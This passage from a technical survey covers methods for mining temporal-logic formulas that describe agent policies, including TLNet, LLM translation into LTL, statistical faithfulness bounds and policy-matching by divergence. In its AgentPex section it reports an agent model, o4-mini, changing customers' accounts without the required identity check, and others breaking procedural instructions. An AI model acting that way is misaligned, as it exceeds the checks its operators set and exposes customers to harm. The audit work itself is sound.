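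TLNet first compares how often each predicate holds always, sometimes or never in the two groups of runs, and discards predicates for which the groups are almost identical. It then trains the network, penalizing it for using the same predicate in several places. Finally, it repeatedly removes the smallest weight and retrains. In one test, skipping this last step reduced accuracy from 95% to 78% and made the formulas much longer.

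The study covered seven policies in three simulated environments:

- **Capture the flag.** A blue agent and a red agent on a grid try to take each other's flags. Four blue policies trained against different red opponents, which pursued the flag, pursued the blue agent, patrolled a boundary or mixed the first two tactics. A fifth faced the flag-seeking opponent without a reward for eliminating it.
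- **Fetch Push.** A robot arm pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle.
- **Robot navigation.** A robot drives to a goal while another object chases it.

For each policy, Yuasa and colleagues collected 500 of its runs as positive examples and 500 runs of a random agent as negative ones. They compared TLNet with two other neural methods and with Bombara and Belta's decision trees, repeating the training ten times. For three policies, the table shows the formula that TLNet and the trees each produced most often, with average accuracy.

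| Policy | TLNet | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, flag-seeking opponent | F(blue at red flag) and G(0.30 blue at red flag, or 0.70 red not at blue flag); 95% | F(blue at red flag, or red at blue flag, or blue outside its territory); 95% |
| Fetch Push | F(block at target) and G(0.41 gripper at block, or 0.59 block at target); 99% | G(gripper not at obstacle); 99% |
| Robot navigation | F(robot at goal) and G(robot not at chaser); 97% | F(robot at goal, or at chaser, or at hazard); 98% |

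The trees were about as accurate as TLNet, but the navigation example shows that an accurate formula can still be a poor description of behavior. A robot that crashed into the chaser on every run would satisfy the tree's formula, which works as a classifier because a random robot rarely gets far. TLNet's formula is much more useful to a reader.

It is less clear that TLNet's formulas are more faithful. Yuasa and colleagues call a formula correct if it matches the task and constraints they had in mind, which tests whether the method recovers the intended behaviour. A policy with unintended behaviour would need a different test. The fixed form also favours TLNet, since every environment was built around a task and a constraint.

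On Fetch Push, TLNet missed the rule that the gripper must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues suggest that the gripper rarely touched it in the data. That is hard to reconcile with the tree's formula, which appears to be this rule and could reach 99% accuracy only if nearly all the random runs broke it. For the opponent that patrols, the tree's printed formula means that the blue agent never reaches the red flag and always stays in its own territory. That sounds like the random agent, so the formula may have been attached to the wrong group.

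Yuasa and colleagues also propose three measures of explanation quality, each averaged over the task and constraint parts, with zero for a missing part:

- **Conciseness** is 1/m, where m is the number of predicates in the part.
- **Consistency** is the share of training runs that produced the most common version of the part, divided by the number of different versions.
- **Strictness** is 1/(P − C + D), where P is the number of available predicates, C the number of "and"s and D the number of "or"s.

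TLNet beat the other neural methods on nearly every comparison, but its results against the trees are less clear. The trees returned the same formula in all ten repetitions for every policy, whereas TLNet's most common formula appeared in 60% to 100% of them. The trees still score only 0.5 for consistency on five of the seven policies, because their formulas lack one of the two parts. The tree's published conciseness score of 0.12 for the policy where the opponent pursues the blue agent appears to be an error, because the formula has one predicate in each part and should score a perfect 1.

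These measures depend only on the form of the formulas. For example, adding an irrelevant condition with "and" makes a formula stricter but not more informative. Yuasa and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work.

Another difficulty is that TLNet can count an "always" formula as satisfied even when a run violates the constraint at some step, because the network replaces minimum and maximum with the kind of soft average that Li, Cai and colleagues warned about. For example, if a constraint has robustness 0.5 at 99 steps of a 100-step run and −1, the worst possible value, at the other step, the true robustness of "always" is −1. With the study's settings, the soft average is about +0.25, so the network treats the constraint as satisfied. A run in which the robot hits the chaser can therefore get a positive score for G(robot not at chaser), a formula that a reader would reasonably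 take to mean that the robot never hits the chaser.

The weights are also hard to interpret. "Red not at blue flag" has a weight of 0.70 against the flag-seeking opponent and 0.56 against the mixed opponent. Yuasa and colleagues conclude that the first policy is more defensive, which makes sense because its opponent goes for the flag more aggressively. But they don't report a separate measure of how much each policy defends, such as the time the blue agent spends near its own flag.

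## Can language models write the formulas?

The learners described so far search through formulas or adjust numbers until a formula fits. A language model can instead write a formula directly from a trace, a person's hypothesis in English, or the instructions given to an agent. These three tasks lead to different kinds of errors in the formulas.

### From a trace to a formula

Işık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis (2024), in *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic*, trained neural networks to take one trace and output an LTL formula that the trace satisfies. They compared a standard transformer (the design behind most language models), a variant modelled on the open model Llama, and Mamba, a newer design that carries a running summary forward instead of comparing every symbol with every other. The training data was an existing set of random formulas, each paired with a trace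 that satisfies it. Each of these traces is an outline that lists only what must hold at each step, and its last part repeats for ever. A formula is correct if it holds on every ordinary trace that fits the outline.

The networks write each operator before its parts, so "a and b" becomes "& a b". A formula written this way is malformed only if it ends before every operator has its parts or continues after they all do. A short program can therefore guarantee valid syntax by controlling when the network may stop. Without this control, about 5% of the transformer's formulas, 7% of the Llama variant's and 0.3% of Mamba's were malformed. The control turned 77% of the malformed outputs into correct formulas.

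On 99,038 test traces, Mamba's formulas were correct 98% of the time, the Llama variant's 96% and the transformer's 94%. Since the formula "true" would score 100%, Işık and colleagues also measured distinctiveness:

distinctiveness = 1 − (other traces that satisfy the formula / all other traces).

The formula "True" scores 0, and a formula that fits only its own trace scores 1. In a batch of 1,000 traces, one Mamba network's formulas averaged 0.95.

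However, a network can easily get a high score by copying the trace. One test trace required b at the second step, d and e at the third, and c at the fourth. All nine trained networks returned X(b and X(d and e and X c)), which states the same requirements in LTL. This formula rejects nearly every other trace, but it is the kind of overfitting that Neider and Gavran warned about. Other formulas contained useless padding, such as 30 X's in a row, and Mamba's formulas averaged almost 18 operators.

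Mamba was 8,327 times as fast as a program that tries every formula with up to four operators. That program used only rudimentary pruning and returned every formula that fit, so the figure doesn't apply to miners such as Bolt. The most distinctive formula in the program's output also scored highly, but selecting it took far longer still.

The main limitation of these networks for describing an agent is that they take only one trace and no negative traces. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) presents a newer transformer designed not to depend on the names of propositions, which would suit agents with their own vocabularies. But it solves the reverse problem of finding a trace that satisfies a given formula.

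### Letting a person choose between formulas

When several formulas fit the traces, a person can help to choose between them without reading any logic. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a learner that shows its user, called the teacher, one trace at a time and asks whether the behaviour is acceptable. It works as follows:

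1. The teacher labels an initial sample of up to ten traces.
2. The learner lists every formula up to a size limit that agrees with the labels, and adopts a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
4. Otherwise the teacher labels the trace, and the learner deletes every formula that the label contradicts. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival replaces it.
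5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing on the list differs from the hypothesis.

Roy and Huang give the example of a delivery robot that should carry one parcel at a time. At one point the hypothesis is G(p implies F X d), "a delivery comes some time after every pickup", and the rival is G(p implies X((not p) U d)), which also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The trace {p}, {p}, {d} satisfies only the hypothesis. The teacher rejects the trace, so the rival replaces the hypothesis.

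The learner can also request hints in plain language. It first requests the kind of problem, such as something required being missing or events coming in the wrong order. It then requests details, and an answer such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery" becomes G(p implies F d). The learner can use the hint to choose which rival formulas to compare first, or to search only formulas that fit it. In the parcel example, it needed 16 labelled traces with the hint and 20 without.

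The experiments covered 36 target formulas, with five runs each. When the learner compared all rivals, every run ended with a formula equivalent to the target, at least on the traces possible in the environment. The table gives the average number of labelled traces, including the initial sample, and the effect of letting the learner use hints about the kind of problem to restrict its search.

| | Any trace allowed | Four simulated environments |
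|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, no hints | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Labels needed, correct hints | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| Runs that succeeded, wrong hints | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

Wrong hints did no harm when they only changed the order of the rivals. Restricting the search saves only about two labels, so changing the order looks better unless the hints are very reliable.

These numbers come from a simulated teacher that never mislabelled a trace and gave its hints as ready-made formulas. A language model would have to translate a real person's hints into formulas, and Roy and Huang did not test that step. The targets were also small, of size seven at most, and the learner's size limit was always one above the true size. With a limit of nine, a single run generated 31 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

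The learner finds out what its teacher wants, so the result is a specification. A description would require answers from the agent's behaviour instead, but distinguishing traces would still help by showing which runs to look for. For example, G(not w) and X(not w) both fit the delivery robot's recorded runs but disagree on the trace {p}, {}, {w}. An investigator can therefore look for a run in which the robot first meets wet floor at the third step or later.

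Such a run can take a long time to turn up by chance. In some experiments the learner compared only three rivals before stopping, and in the simulated environments it ended with a wrong formula 135 times. Sixty random runs exposed only 3 of these errors, and 300 exposed 21.

### From English to LTL

A researcher who has watched the robot may already have a hypothesis, such as "it never picks up a second parcel before delivering the first". Language models can translate such a hypothesis into LTL, but they make many mistakes.

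*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on translating English sentences into LTL. The sentences came from textbooks and a collection of tricky cases, and the models were told which propositions to use. A formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference answer. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24% of the formulas were correct, and about half were not valid LTL. The models did much better when the prompt asked them to complete Python code that builds the formula piece by piece. The best combination of model and prompt reached 72%.

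Most of those models are old, and the weakest is GPT-3.5. But Claude 4.5 was correct on only 38% to 59% of a set of security requirements, depending on the prompt, even when it was given the propositions. The most common mistake was to give a temporal operator the wrong scope, so that "always" or "next" covered too much or too little of the sentence. Models also sometimes wrote F instead of G, or the reverse.

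Newer models still often fail on complicated formulas. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 random formulas and 578 rewritten versions, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Faulty paraphrases caused some of the errors, since correcting 29% of the paraphrases by hand raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Random formulas are also stranger than most hypotheses about an agent, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 76% on an older benchmark with smaller formulas.

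Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, tried to make small models usable for translating requirements into formulas, so that companies could translate confidential requirements on their own computers. Their system puts similar solved examples into the prompt, blocks any symbol that would break the grammar, and returns a parser's error messages to the model. It can also check whether a set of formulas is contradictory. On 70 test sentences, the best version raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 69% to 79% and the weaker Mistral-7B's from 7% to 40%.

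The solved examples mattered more than the grammar. When the grammar was included in the prompt and enforced, but no examples were retrieved, 97% of Qwen's formulas were valid but only 50% were correct, fewer than with no help. On a harder set of 36 sentences, accuracy fell from 75% to 50% after the researchers removed examples that closely matched the test.

The table shows three translations from the experiments with Qwen, some with LTLGuard's help and some without.

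| Sentence | Expected formula | Formula produced | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message is left undelivered. | G(message implies F delivered) | G delivered | requires a delivery at every step |
| Every order is eventually shipped. | G(order implies F shipped) | G F shipped | loses the link between orders and shipments |
| After p, always q. | G(p implies G q) | G(p implies X G q) | q need not hold at the same step as p |

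LTLGuard translated "every message is eventually delivered" correctly, so its mistake in the first row came only from the change in wording. The last row is arguably not an error, because "after" can be read either way. When Andresel and colleagues accepted plausible alternative readings, the score on the harder set rose from 50% to 64%.

These studies mostly concern the version of LTL in which executions never end. Recordings are finite traces, on which formulas such as G F d mean something different, so a prompt should state which version applies.

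### Rules from the agent's own instructions

A language-model agent usually comes with a long prompt that sets out how it should behave, so the investigator doesn't have to invent hypotheses. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from such prompts and checks an agent's records against them. A language model reads the prompt and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and lists only the rules they state explicitly. For an airline's customer-service agent, AgentPex found 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. The rules stay in English, and a language model judges in separate calls whether each record complies.

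AgentPex checked 424 records of three models handling airline, retail and telecom customers. The benchmark that supplied the tasks gives full marks if the final database and the agent's final communication are right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in 58 records, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%).

Many of the violations were minor. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which Claude did 449 times, GPT-4.1 29 times and o4-mini never. But o4-mini was the only model that changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times. In a spot check of telecom records, people confirmed all 13 violations they examined. They looked at only two records that AgentPex had passed, so the check gives almost no information about how many violations AgentPex misses.

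Checking some of these rules does not require a language model. The rule that Claude kept breaking is G(not(m and c)), where m means "writes to the customer" and c means "calls a tool", and a program can read both propositions from the log. Sharma and colleagues recommend using exact checks for such rules and keeping language models for matters such as tone.

AgentPex is good at detecting when an agent breaks its instructions, but it has no rule for a habit that the instructions don't mention. Because the prompt forbids subjective comments, AgentPex reported seven cases in which Claude offered customers a personal opinion, such as telling one that her new itinerary "makes more sense". Without that instruction, it would have had no output rule against those remarks. Likewise, if an agent always listed the most expensive flight first and no instruction covered the order of flights, it could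 comply with every extracted rule. AgentPex also has a model predict the steps that a task should take and flags departures from them, but this too compares the agent with an expectation about the task rather than looking for regularities in what the agent does.

### Propose and check

The safest way to use a language model for these jobs is to treat its output as a proposal. The model can read a sample of trajectories, the agent's instructions or a researcher's notes, and suggest formulas. An exact program then evaluates each formula on every trace from the agent and the comparison set, and reports how often the formula holds, how often its condition occurs and which runs break it. Evaluating a formula of size five on 1,000 traces of 100 steps requires computing 500,000 truth values, which is trivial for a computer. The audit method of Alamdari and colleagues divides the work in a similar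 way.

This arrangement catches many bad translations. If the model turns "no message is left undelivered" into G delivered, the formula will fail within the first few traces. A mistranslation that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the hypothesis is "a delivery follows every pickup" and the model writes F d. This formula holds on every run with at least one delivery, so the researcher may believe the stronger claim has passed.

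To prevent this, Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate each formula back into an English sentence, which they ask the user to confirm. Their system also has a language model explain the sentence, but the user approves only the rule-based sentence. Showing the user a trace would also work here. Anyone who means that a delivery follows every pickup will reject the trace {p}, {d}, {p}, which satisfies F d even though no delivery follows the second pickup.

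Checking the formulas a language model proposes cannot supply the ones it missed. Bolt's enumeration covers every small formula over the given propositions, treating formulas that agree on all the traces as equivalent. A language model doesn't guarantee this coverage, and a list of fifty confirmed formulas looks just as convincing if the most important one is missing. However, a model that reads the raw trajectories can propose new propositions, which a miner cannot do. For example, if the delivery robot's parcel sometimes ends up on the floor, the model might suggest a label for that.

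The comparison set can reveal some gaps in the proposed formulas. If every confirmed formula also holds on the other robot's traces, none of them captures what distinguishes the two robots, and an exact miner can search for it. The comparison can't reveal a missing formula for a habit that both robots share.

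## Is the formula true of the policy or only of the recorded runs?

Every learner described so far checks its formulas against recorded traces, which can't expose a robot that crosses wet floor only when a certain door is shut if the door was open in every recording. Faithfulness is the degree to which a description is true of the policy itself, including in runs that nobody used to learn it. It has three parts:

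- agreement on fresh runs, recorded under the same conditions as the old ones;
- agreement under changed conditions, such as a new starting position, a shut door or a different kind of customer;
- agreement with the policy's action preferences, which are the probabilities it gives to the available actions in each state.

Two policies can choose actions with different probabilities even if their recorded runs look alike. At the edge of a puddle, one robot might go round with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.6. If each met a puddle only once in the recordings, both may have gone round it, but G(not w) describes the first robot's policy far better.

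### How much do 300 clean runs prove?

Suppose an investigator writes down G(not w) and then records 300 new runs in which the robot always stays off wet floor. Let r be the violation rate, the probability that a single run violates the formula. If the runs are independent, the probability of no violations in 300 runs is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. For r = 1% this is 0.049, so a robot with a violation rate of 1% or more would get through all 300 runs without a violation less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1%. For n runs without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/n.

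The calculation is only valid if the investigator chose the formula before seeing the 300 runs. A miner that searches those same runs for a formula has many chances to find one that fits by luck. The union bound corrects for this. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. With m candidate formulas, the probability that any formula with a violation rate above r survives all n runs is therefore at most m(1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

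r = (ln m + ln 20) / n.

The table applies the formula to 300 clean runs.

| How the investigator chose the formula | Candidates | Upper bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it down in advance | 1 | 1.0% |
| Picked it from a short list | 20 | 2.0% |
| Picked it from the capture-the-flag formulas described below | 640 | 3.2% |
| Picked it from the formulas of size eight over two propositions | 119,000 | 4.9% |
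| Picked it from the formulas of size 15 over two propositions | 40 billion | 9.1% |

The candidates include every formula the search could have returned, even those it never reached. The penalty grows slowly, with the logarithm of their number. Still, it is usually easier to test the formula on another 300 runs. If it holds on all of them, it has a bound of 1%, however many candidates were considered on the first set. If it fails and the investigator goes back to mining, the second set no longer counts as new data for testing the next formula.

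Three hundred runs are too few to find rare behaviors. If the robot does something in one run out of 1,000, the probability that it never happens in 300 runs is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Over 100,000 deliveries, the robot would do it about 100 times.

Conditional formulas need even more data. Suppose G(w implies F d) holds on all 300 runs, but the robot touches wet floor in only 12 of them. The other 288 satisfy the formula vacuously, so the upper bound on how often the robot fails to deliver after touching wet floor is based on only those 12 runs and is about 22%.

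The same kind of calculation works for a formula that a few runs violate. Three violations in 300 runs give an estimated violation rate of 1% and a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%.

All these figures are valid only if future runs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so the policy, the environment and the mixture of starting states must stay the same. A language-model agent must also keep the same model version and sampling settings, and receive the same kinds of request. Li and colleagues' guarantee for their learned formulas relies on a similar assumption.

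Given a complete and sufficiently small model of the policy and its environment, a probabilistic model checker can compute the violation rate exactly, without sampling. Roy and colleagues use dedicated model checkers to guide their search for formulas.

### When future runs come from somewhere else

Suppose 270 of the 300 clean runs were on dry days and 30 on rainy days, and the robot then moves to a city where it rains half the time. The 30 rainy runs show only that the violation rate on rainy days is below about 10%. The overall rate in the new city could therefore be nearly 5%, although the original calculation gave 1%.

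Wang and colleagues handle such changes by weighting each recorded run by how much more likely it is under the new conditions than under the old ones. In the example, each rainy run gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each dry run a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Uneven weights make estimates less reliable, and Wang and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

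Here it is 108, so the 300 runs are worth about 108 for estimating an average in the new city.

The mathematical guarantee requires the exact weights, which are rarely known for complicated trajectories. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing how close a run's nearest neighbours are in the old data and in the new. In their experiments, the weighting hardly changed the results once they had refitted the formula to some data from the new setting. Weighting can't help with a condition that never occurred in the old data. For example, if the door was always open, there are no runs with a shut door to weight more heavily.

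Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the conditions can change. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) predicts how a run will continue and proves a lower limit on its robustness, which holds with a chosen probability if the new distribution of runs is close enough to the old one. The calculation is simpler for violation rates. If no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points, an upper bound of 1% becomes 6%. The five-point limit is hard to justify, since that requires knowing something about the new conditions before seeing them.

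### Formulas that fit almost anything

A formula can pass all these tests because it rules out almost nothing. Suppose a miner scores formulas by the share of the robot's runs that satisfy them. F d, "it eventually delivers", might hold on 97% of runs. F(d or w) holds on at least as many, because every run with a delivery also satisfies it. F(d or w or not p) holds on almost all runs, since it requires only one step at which the robot delivers, touches wet floor or isn't picking anything up. Adding an alternative with "or" can never lower the score, so the miner tends to select formulas that are true of any agent.

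Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call these "catch-all" explanations. Using negative traces from another agent makes catch-all formulas less likely to be chosen, because they are true of that agent too, but the description then depends on which agent was used. To avoid this dependence, Yuasa and colleagues compare the policy's action probabilities with those of new policies trained to satisfy each candidate formula, which requires access to the policy itself.

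A robot trained to satisfy F(d or w or not p) succeeds almost immediately whatever it does. It can succeed without learning to deliver parcels, so its actions will probably look nothing like the delivery robot's, and the formula will score badly.

### Training a policy for each candidate

Every candidate has the form F(task) and G(constraint), a form TLNet later adopted. The experimenter supplies a list of predicates, such as "the robot is within 0.3 of the goal". Each predicate appears exactly once, with or without "not", in either the task or the constraint. The task and the constraint each contain at least one predicate and consist of up to two clauses joined by "and" or "or". These formulas therefore can't express rules about order, such as "a delivery follows every pickup".

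A candidate is stored as a string of 3N + 2 bits for N predicates. Three bits per predicate record whether it is negated, which part it belongs to and which clause. The last two bits specify how each part combines its clauses. The method scores a candidate as follows:

1. It converts the formula into a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the formula the agent has satisfied. Some states are traps, from which the formula can no longer come true.
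2. It turns the machine into a reward. Progress earns points and entering a trap loses them, in proportion to the robustness of the condition involved. In some environments the agent also earns a little for getting close to the next condition.
3. It trains a new policy on this reward by reinforcement learning. Several policies may be equally good, so in two of the environments it trains three copies. The text of the paper says that it keeps the copy with the most varied actions, but the printed algorithm keeps the one that best matches the target.
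4. It discards the formula if the new policy earns too little reward, since the formula may be impossible to satisfy.
5. It samples random states, leaving out those where the machine is in a trap, and compares the new policy's action probabilities with the target's.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which appeared earlier as a measure of information gain. At a state s, let A(a) be the probability that the new policy takes action a, and T(a) the probability that the target does. The divergence is

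D(s) = sum over actions a of A(a) log(A(a) / T(a)).

D(s) is zero when the two policies have identical action probabilities in state s, and it grows as the new policy gives more probability to actions that the target rarely takes. The overall score is a weighted average of D(s) over the sampled states, and lower is better. Before normalisation, the weight of a state is 1 − H(s)/H_max, where H(s) is the entropy of the target's action probabilities and H_max is the largest possible entropy. States where the target nearly always takes the same action therefore count most.

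Suppose the delivery robot is at the edge of a puddle and can go around it or cross it. The table compares the robot's policy with two new policies, using base-2 logarithms.

| Policy | Goes round | Crosses | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot (target) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Trained for F d and G(not w) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.15 bits |
| Trained for F d alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.97 bits |

The first formula, G(not w), matches much better. But if the delivery robot passes ten puddles on a typical run, it gets its wheels wet in 65% of runs (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the formula is false of most of them. The divergence is still small because the version used here barely penalises a new policy for never doing something that the target does occasionally. A formula can therefore match the target's preferences well even when it is false of most of the target's runs, so anyone using the method should also check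 the runs.

The weighting also ignores any state where the target is completely indifferent, because such a state has an entropy of H_max and so a weight of zero. Yet Yuasa and colleagues argue that access to the policy is useful partly because it shows where an agent has no strong preference, which could help to choose between explanations.

Training a policy for every candidate formula takes a lot of compute, so the method uses a local search. It starts with a random formula, scores all the formulas that differ from it by one bit, and moves to the best. If none is better, it tries changing how the clauses combine, then explores the neighbours of up to three of the next-best formulas. It stops when it finds no improvement. Yuasa and colleagues repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

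### How often did the search find the right formula?

Yuasa and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In each, they trained a target policy to satisfy a known formula from the class and checked whether the search recovered it:

- In capture the flag, a blue agent on a grid must reach the red flag while a red agent defends its border. The known formula was "eventually blue is at the red flag and red is not at the blue flag, and blue always either keeps away from red or is in its own territory".
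- In the parking environment, a car must reach a parking space without getting too close to the walls or another car.
- In robot navigation, a simulated vehicle must reach a goal and avoid hazards and a vase.

| Environment | Predicates | Candidate formulas | Searches that ended at the known formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 4 | 640 | 2 of 10 |
| Parking | 3 | 96 | 3 of 8 |
| Robot navigation | 3 | 96 | 6 of 8 |

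According to the paper's text, all eight searches succeeded for robot navigation, but the published results show six successes. In every environment the known formula had the lowest divergence of any returned, so choosing the best result from several searches identified it, but a single search would often have failed. The method no longer found the known formula when Yuasa and colleagues removed the weights or either of the two extra search steps.

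These were favourable tests because the right answer was always among the candidates, and the target had learned it through the same training procedure. In parking and robot navigation, the reported divergence for the known formula is 0.00. Two separately trained networks would rarely match so closely, so the target and the new policy may have been identical, trained from the same random seed. An investigator studying someone else's network would not have that advantage.

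Yuasa and colleagues also trained a navigation robot on an ordinary reward instead of a formula. It earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and its reward also depended on whether it hit a hazard. It reached the goal in about 60% of runs and sometimes hit the vase, which carried no penalty. Eight searches returned three formulas:

| Formula | Searches | Divergence (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
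| F(at goal, or not at vase) and G(not in hazard) | 1 | 3.0501 |
| F(not at goal) and G(not in hazard, or not at vase) | 5 | 3.0504 |
| F(at goal, or in hazard) and G(not at vase) | 2 | 3.0508 |

The three formulas have very different meanings, but their divergences differ by about 0.02%. Random variation in training could easily change their ranking. All three formulas also fit poorly. When the target had learned a formula, a wrong candidate scored 2.64 × 10⁻⁴, better than any of these three.

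Yuasa and colleagues consider the first formula reasonable because the robot learned to avoid hazards but didn't always reach the goal. Yet any robot that doesn't start at the vase satisfies the formula's task part at the first step. The second formula, which most searches returned, requires only that the robot is away from the goal at some point and is never at a hazard and the vase at the same time. The method requires every predicate to appear in the formula, and joining an irrelevant one with "or" is a way to make it harmless.

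Yuasa and colleagues also interpret a wrong answer in the parking environment as informative. Two searches ended at a formula in which the car eventually meets the other car, and they take this to reflect the target's occasional collisions. But the known formula scored far better, so the simpler explanation is that the searches got stuck.

### Different aims, same policy

A low divergence shows that an agent trained for the formula behaves like the target in the sampled states, but the two may still have different aims. Suppose the delivery robot's building has a painted line on the floor that always stays dry. "Keep off wet floor" and "stay on the line" would then produce the same policy, both with zero divergence. Only a changed environment, such as one where the line runs through a puddle, could distinguish them. The same ambiguity arises in goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns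 a goal that coincided with the intended one during training.

In their later study of TLNet, Yuasa and colleagues trained two capture-the-flag policies, one that earned 0.5 points for eliminating the red agent and one that earned nothing for it. The mined formulas were the same, with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 for the first policy and 0.31 and 0.69 for the second. Yuasa and colleagues argue that this is correct, because an agent has to stop the red agent to win, whether or not it earns points for doing so. Such a formula describes behaviour and can't be used to recover the reward.

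Conversely, one aim can lead to many policies. If the left and right corridors are equally good, a robot trained to deliver parcels may always go left while the target always goes right. The divergence is then large even though "it eventually delivers" is true of both. Training three copies makes a match more likely, but three are unlikely to be enough when many routes are equally good.

Random states can reveal preferences that normal runs never show, which is an advantage over trace mining. But training does little to make a network behave sensibly in states it never reaches, so some of the divergence may come from arbitrary choices that don't affect its behaviour in use.

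The method also requires a lot of computing. Each capture-the-flag search scored between 42 and 73 formulas and trained three policies for each formula. The ten searches scored about 530 formulas in total, which required roughly 1,600 training runs unless they shared results. Scoring all 640 possible formulas would have taken 1,920 runs and guaranteed finding the lowest-scoring one. In parking, the eight searches scored about 257 formulas in total, but the search space contained only 96, so trying every formula once would have taken less computing. A local search only makes sense for longer lists of predicates, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with the length of the list. TLNet, which went back to classifying recorded runs, takes two to three minutes per formula.

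*Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines learning a formula with building a controller, but the goal is instead a new agent that imitates demonstrations and whose task is stated explicitly as an STL formula. This is a good way to obtain an agent with a known specification, but it leaves open whether the formula is true of the agent that gave the demonstrations.

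### Recognising an agent on new problems

A formula that names particular objects can't be tested on a problem with different ones. "Parcel 3 is eventually delivered" has no meaning in a building with two parcels. *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning* (Lequen, 2026) solves this with first-order temporal logic, which adds "for every" and "there is" to the usual operators. "For every parcel x, F delivered(x)" applies to any number of parcels.

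PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems. One family of problems in it, Childsnack, involves making sandwiches in a kitchen, putting them on trays and serving them to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. Lequen wrote three planners with different habits:

- the greedy planner takes each sandwich to a child as soon as it is made;
- the second planner makes all the sandwiches before serving any, starting with the gluten-free ones;
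- the third planner does the same but makes the gluten-free ones last.

The learner received the three planners' solutions to one, two or three small problems, with one planner's solutions as positive traces and the others' as negative. For each formula shape up to a size limit, it fixes the types of object the formula refers to, and a MaxSAT solver fills in the operators and predicates. One resulting formula recognises the greedy planner perfectly. It means that every sandwich goes onto a tray immediately after someone makes it.

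Lequen tested the formulas on 20 new problems. The table shows the share of traces that the best formula classified correctly.

| Planner | Two operators | Three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 67% with one variable, 100% with two | 100% |
| Gluten-free first | 67% | 100%, except 67% with two variables and three training problems |
| Gluten-free last | 100% | 100% |

A formula that scores 67% does no better than always answering "no", which is right for two of the three planners. The 100% scores are impressive for formulas learned from so few examples, but Lequen selected each "best" formula by its accuracy on the test problems. For the greedy planner, one setting with a 100% score produced 624 formulas to choose from. If the 60 test traces were independent, a perfect score would bound the error rate at about 5% for a formula chosen in advance, but at about 16% for the best of 624. The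 traces aren't fully independent, since each problem supplies three of them, so the real uncertainty is greater. Testing the selected formulas on a separate set of problems would have avoided this selection bias.

Some of the formulas are also convincing because they make sense. In another family of problems, a worker walks to a gate to tighten nuts, passing single-use spanners on the way. Lequen designed one planner to always collect every spanner, and the learner found the formula that exactly matches this design, "for every spanner x, F carried(x)", within seconds.

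A formula can fit new problems better than it fits the training data. The learner inferred that the greedy planner eventually brings a tray back to the kitchen. This was true in all the test problems but false in the smallest training problem, which had as many trays as children, so no tray had to come back. A learner that required a perfect fit to the training data would have rejected the formula.

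These results show that a short formula can transfer to new problems when the agent has a simple habit. The planners were ordinary programs designed to differ in an obvious way, and the goals in the new problems were similar to those in the old ones. A trained network may have no habit that a formula with three operators can describe.

### A procedure for checking a mined formula

An investigator can test the different parts of faithfulness in the following order:

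1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the formula, the definitions of its propositions and the exact version of the policy before recording anything new. State whether the claim is "never" or "in at most 1% of runs".
2. **Record held-out runs under the usual conditions.** Use at least 300, or 3,000 if a one-in-a-thousand habit would matter. Report the number of violations, the upper bound, and how many runs actually tested a conditional formula. Check the formula on an agent that acts at random too, since a formula that also holds on nearly all of its runs may be a catch-all.
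3. **Change the starting states.** Move the robot, shut doors, put the puddles elsewhere and vary the number of parcels. Report each setting separately, because an average can hide one in which the formula always fails. With ten settings and 300 clean runs in each, the 95% bound that covers all ten at once is 1.8%. Include settings where rival formulas make different predictions, such as a painted line that leads through a puddle.
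4. **Query the action probabilities, if they are available.** Place the robot at the edge of a puddle and read off the probability that it crosses. If this is 0.001, one query reveals it, whereas 300 visits to the puddle would miss it with probability 0.74.
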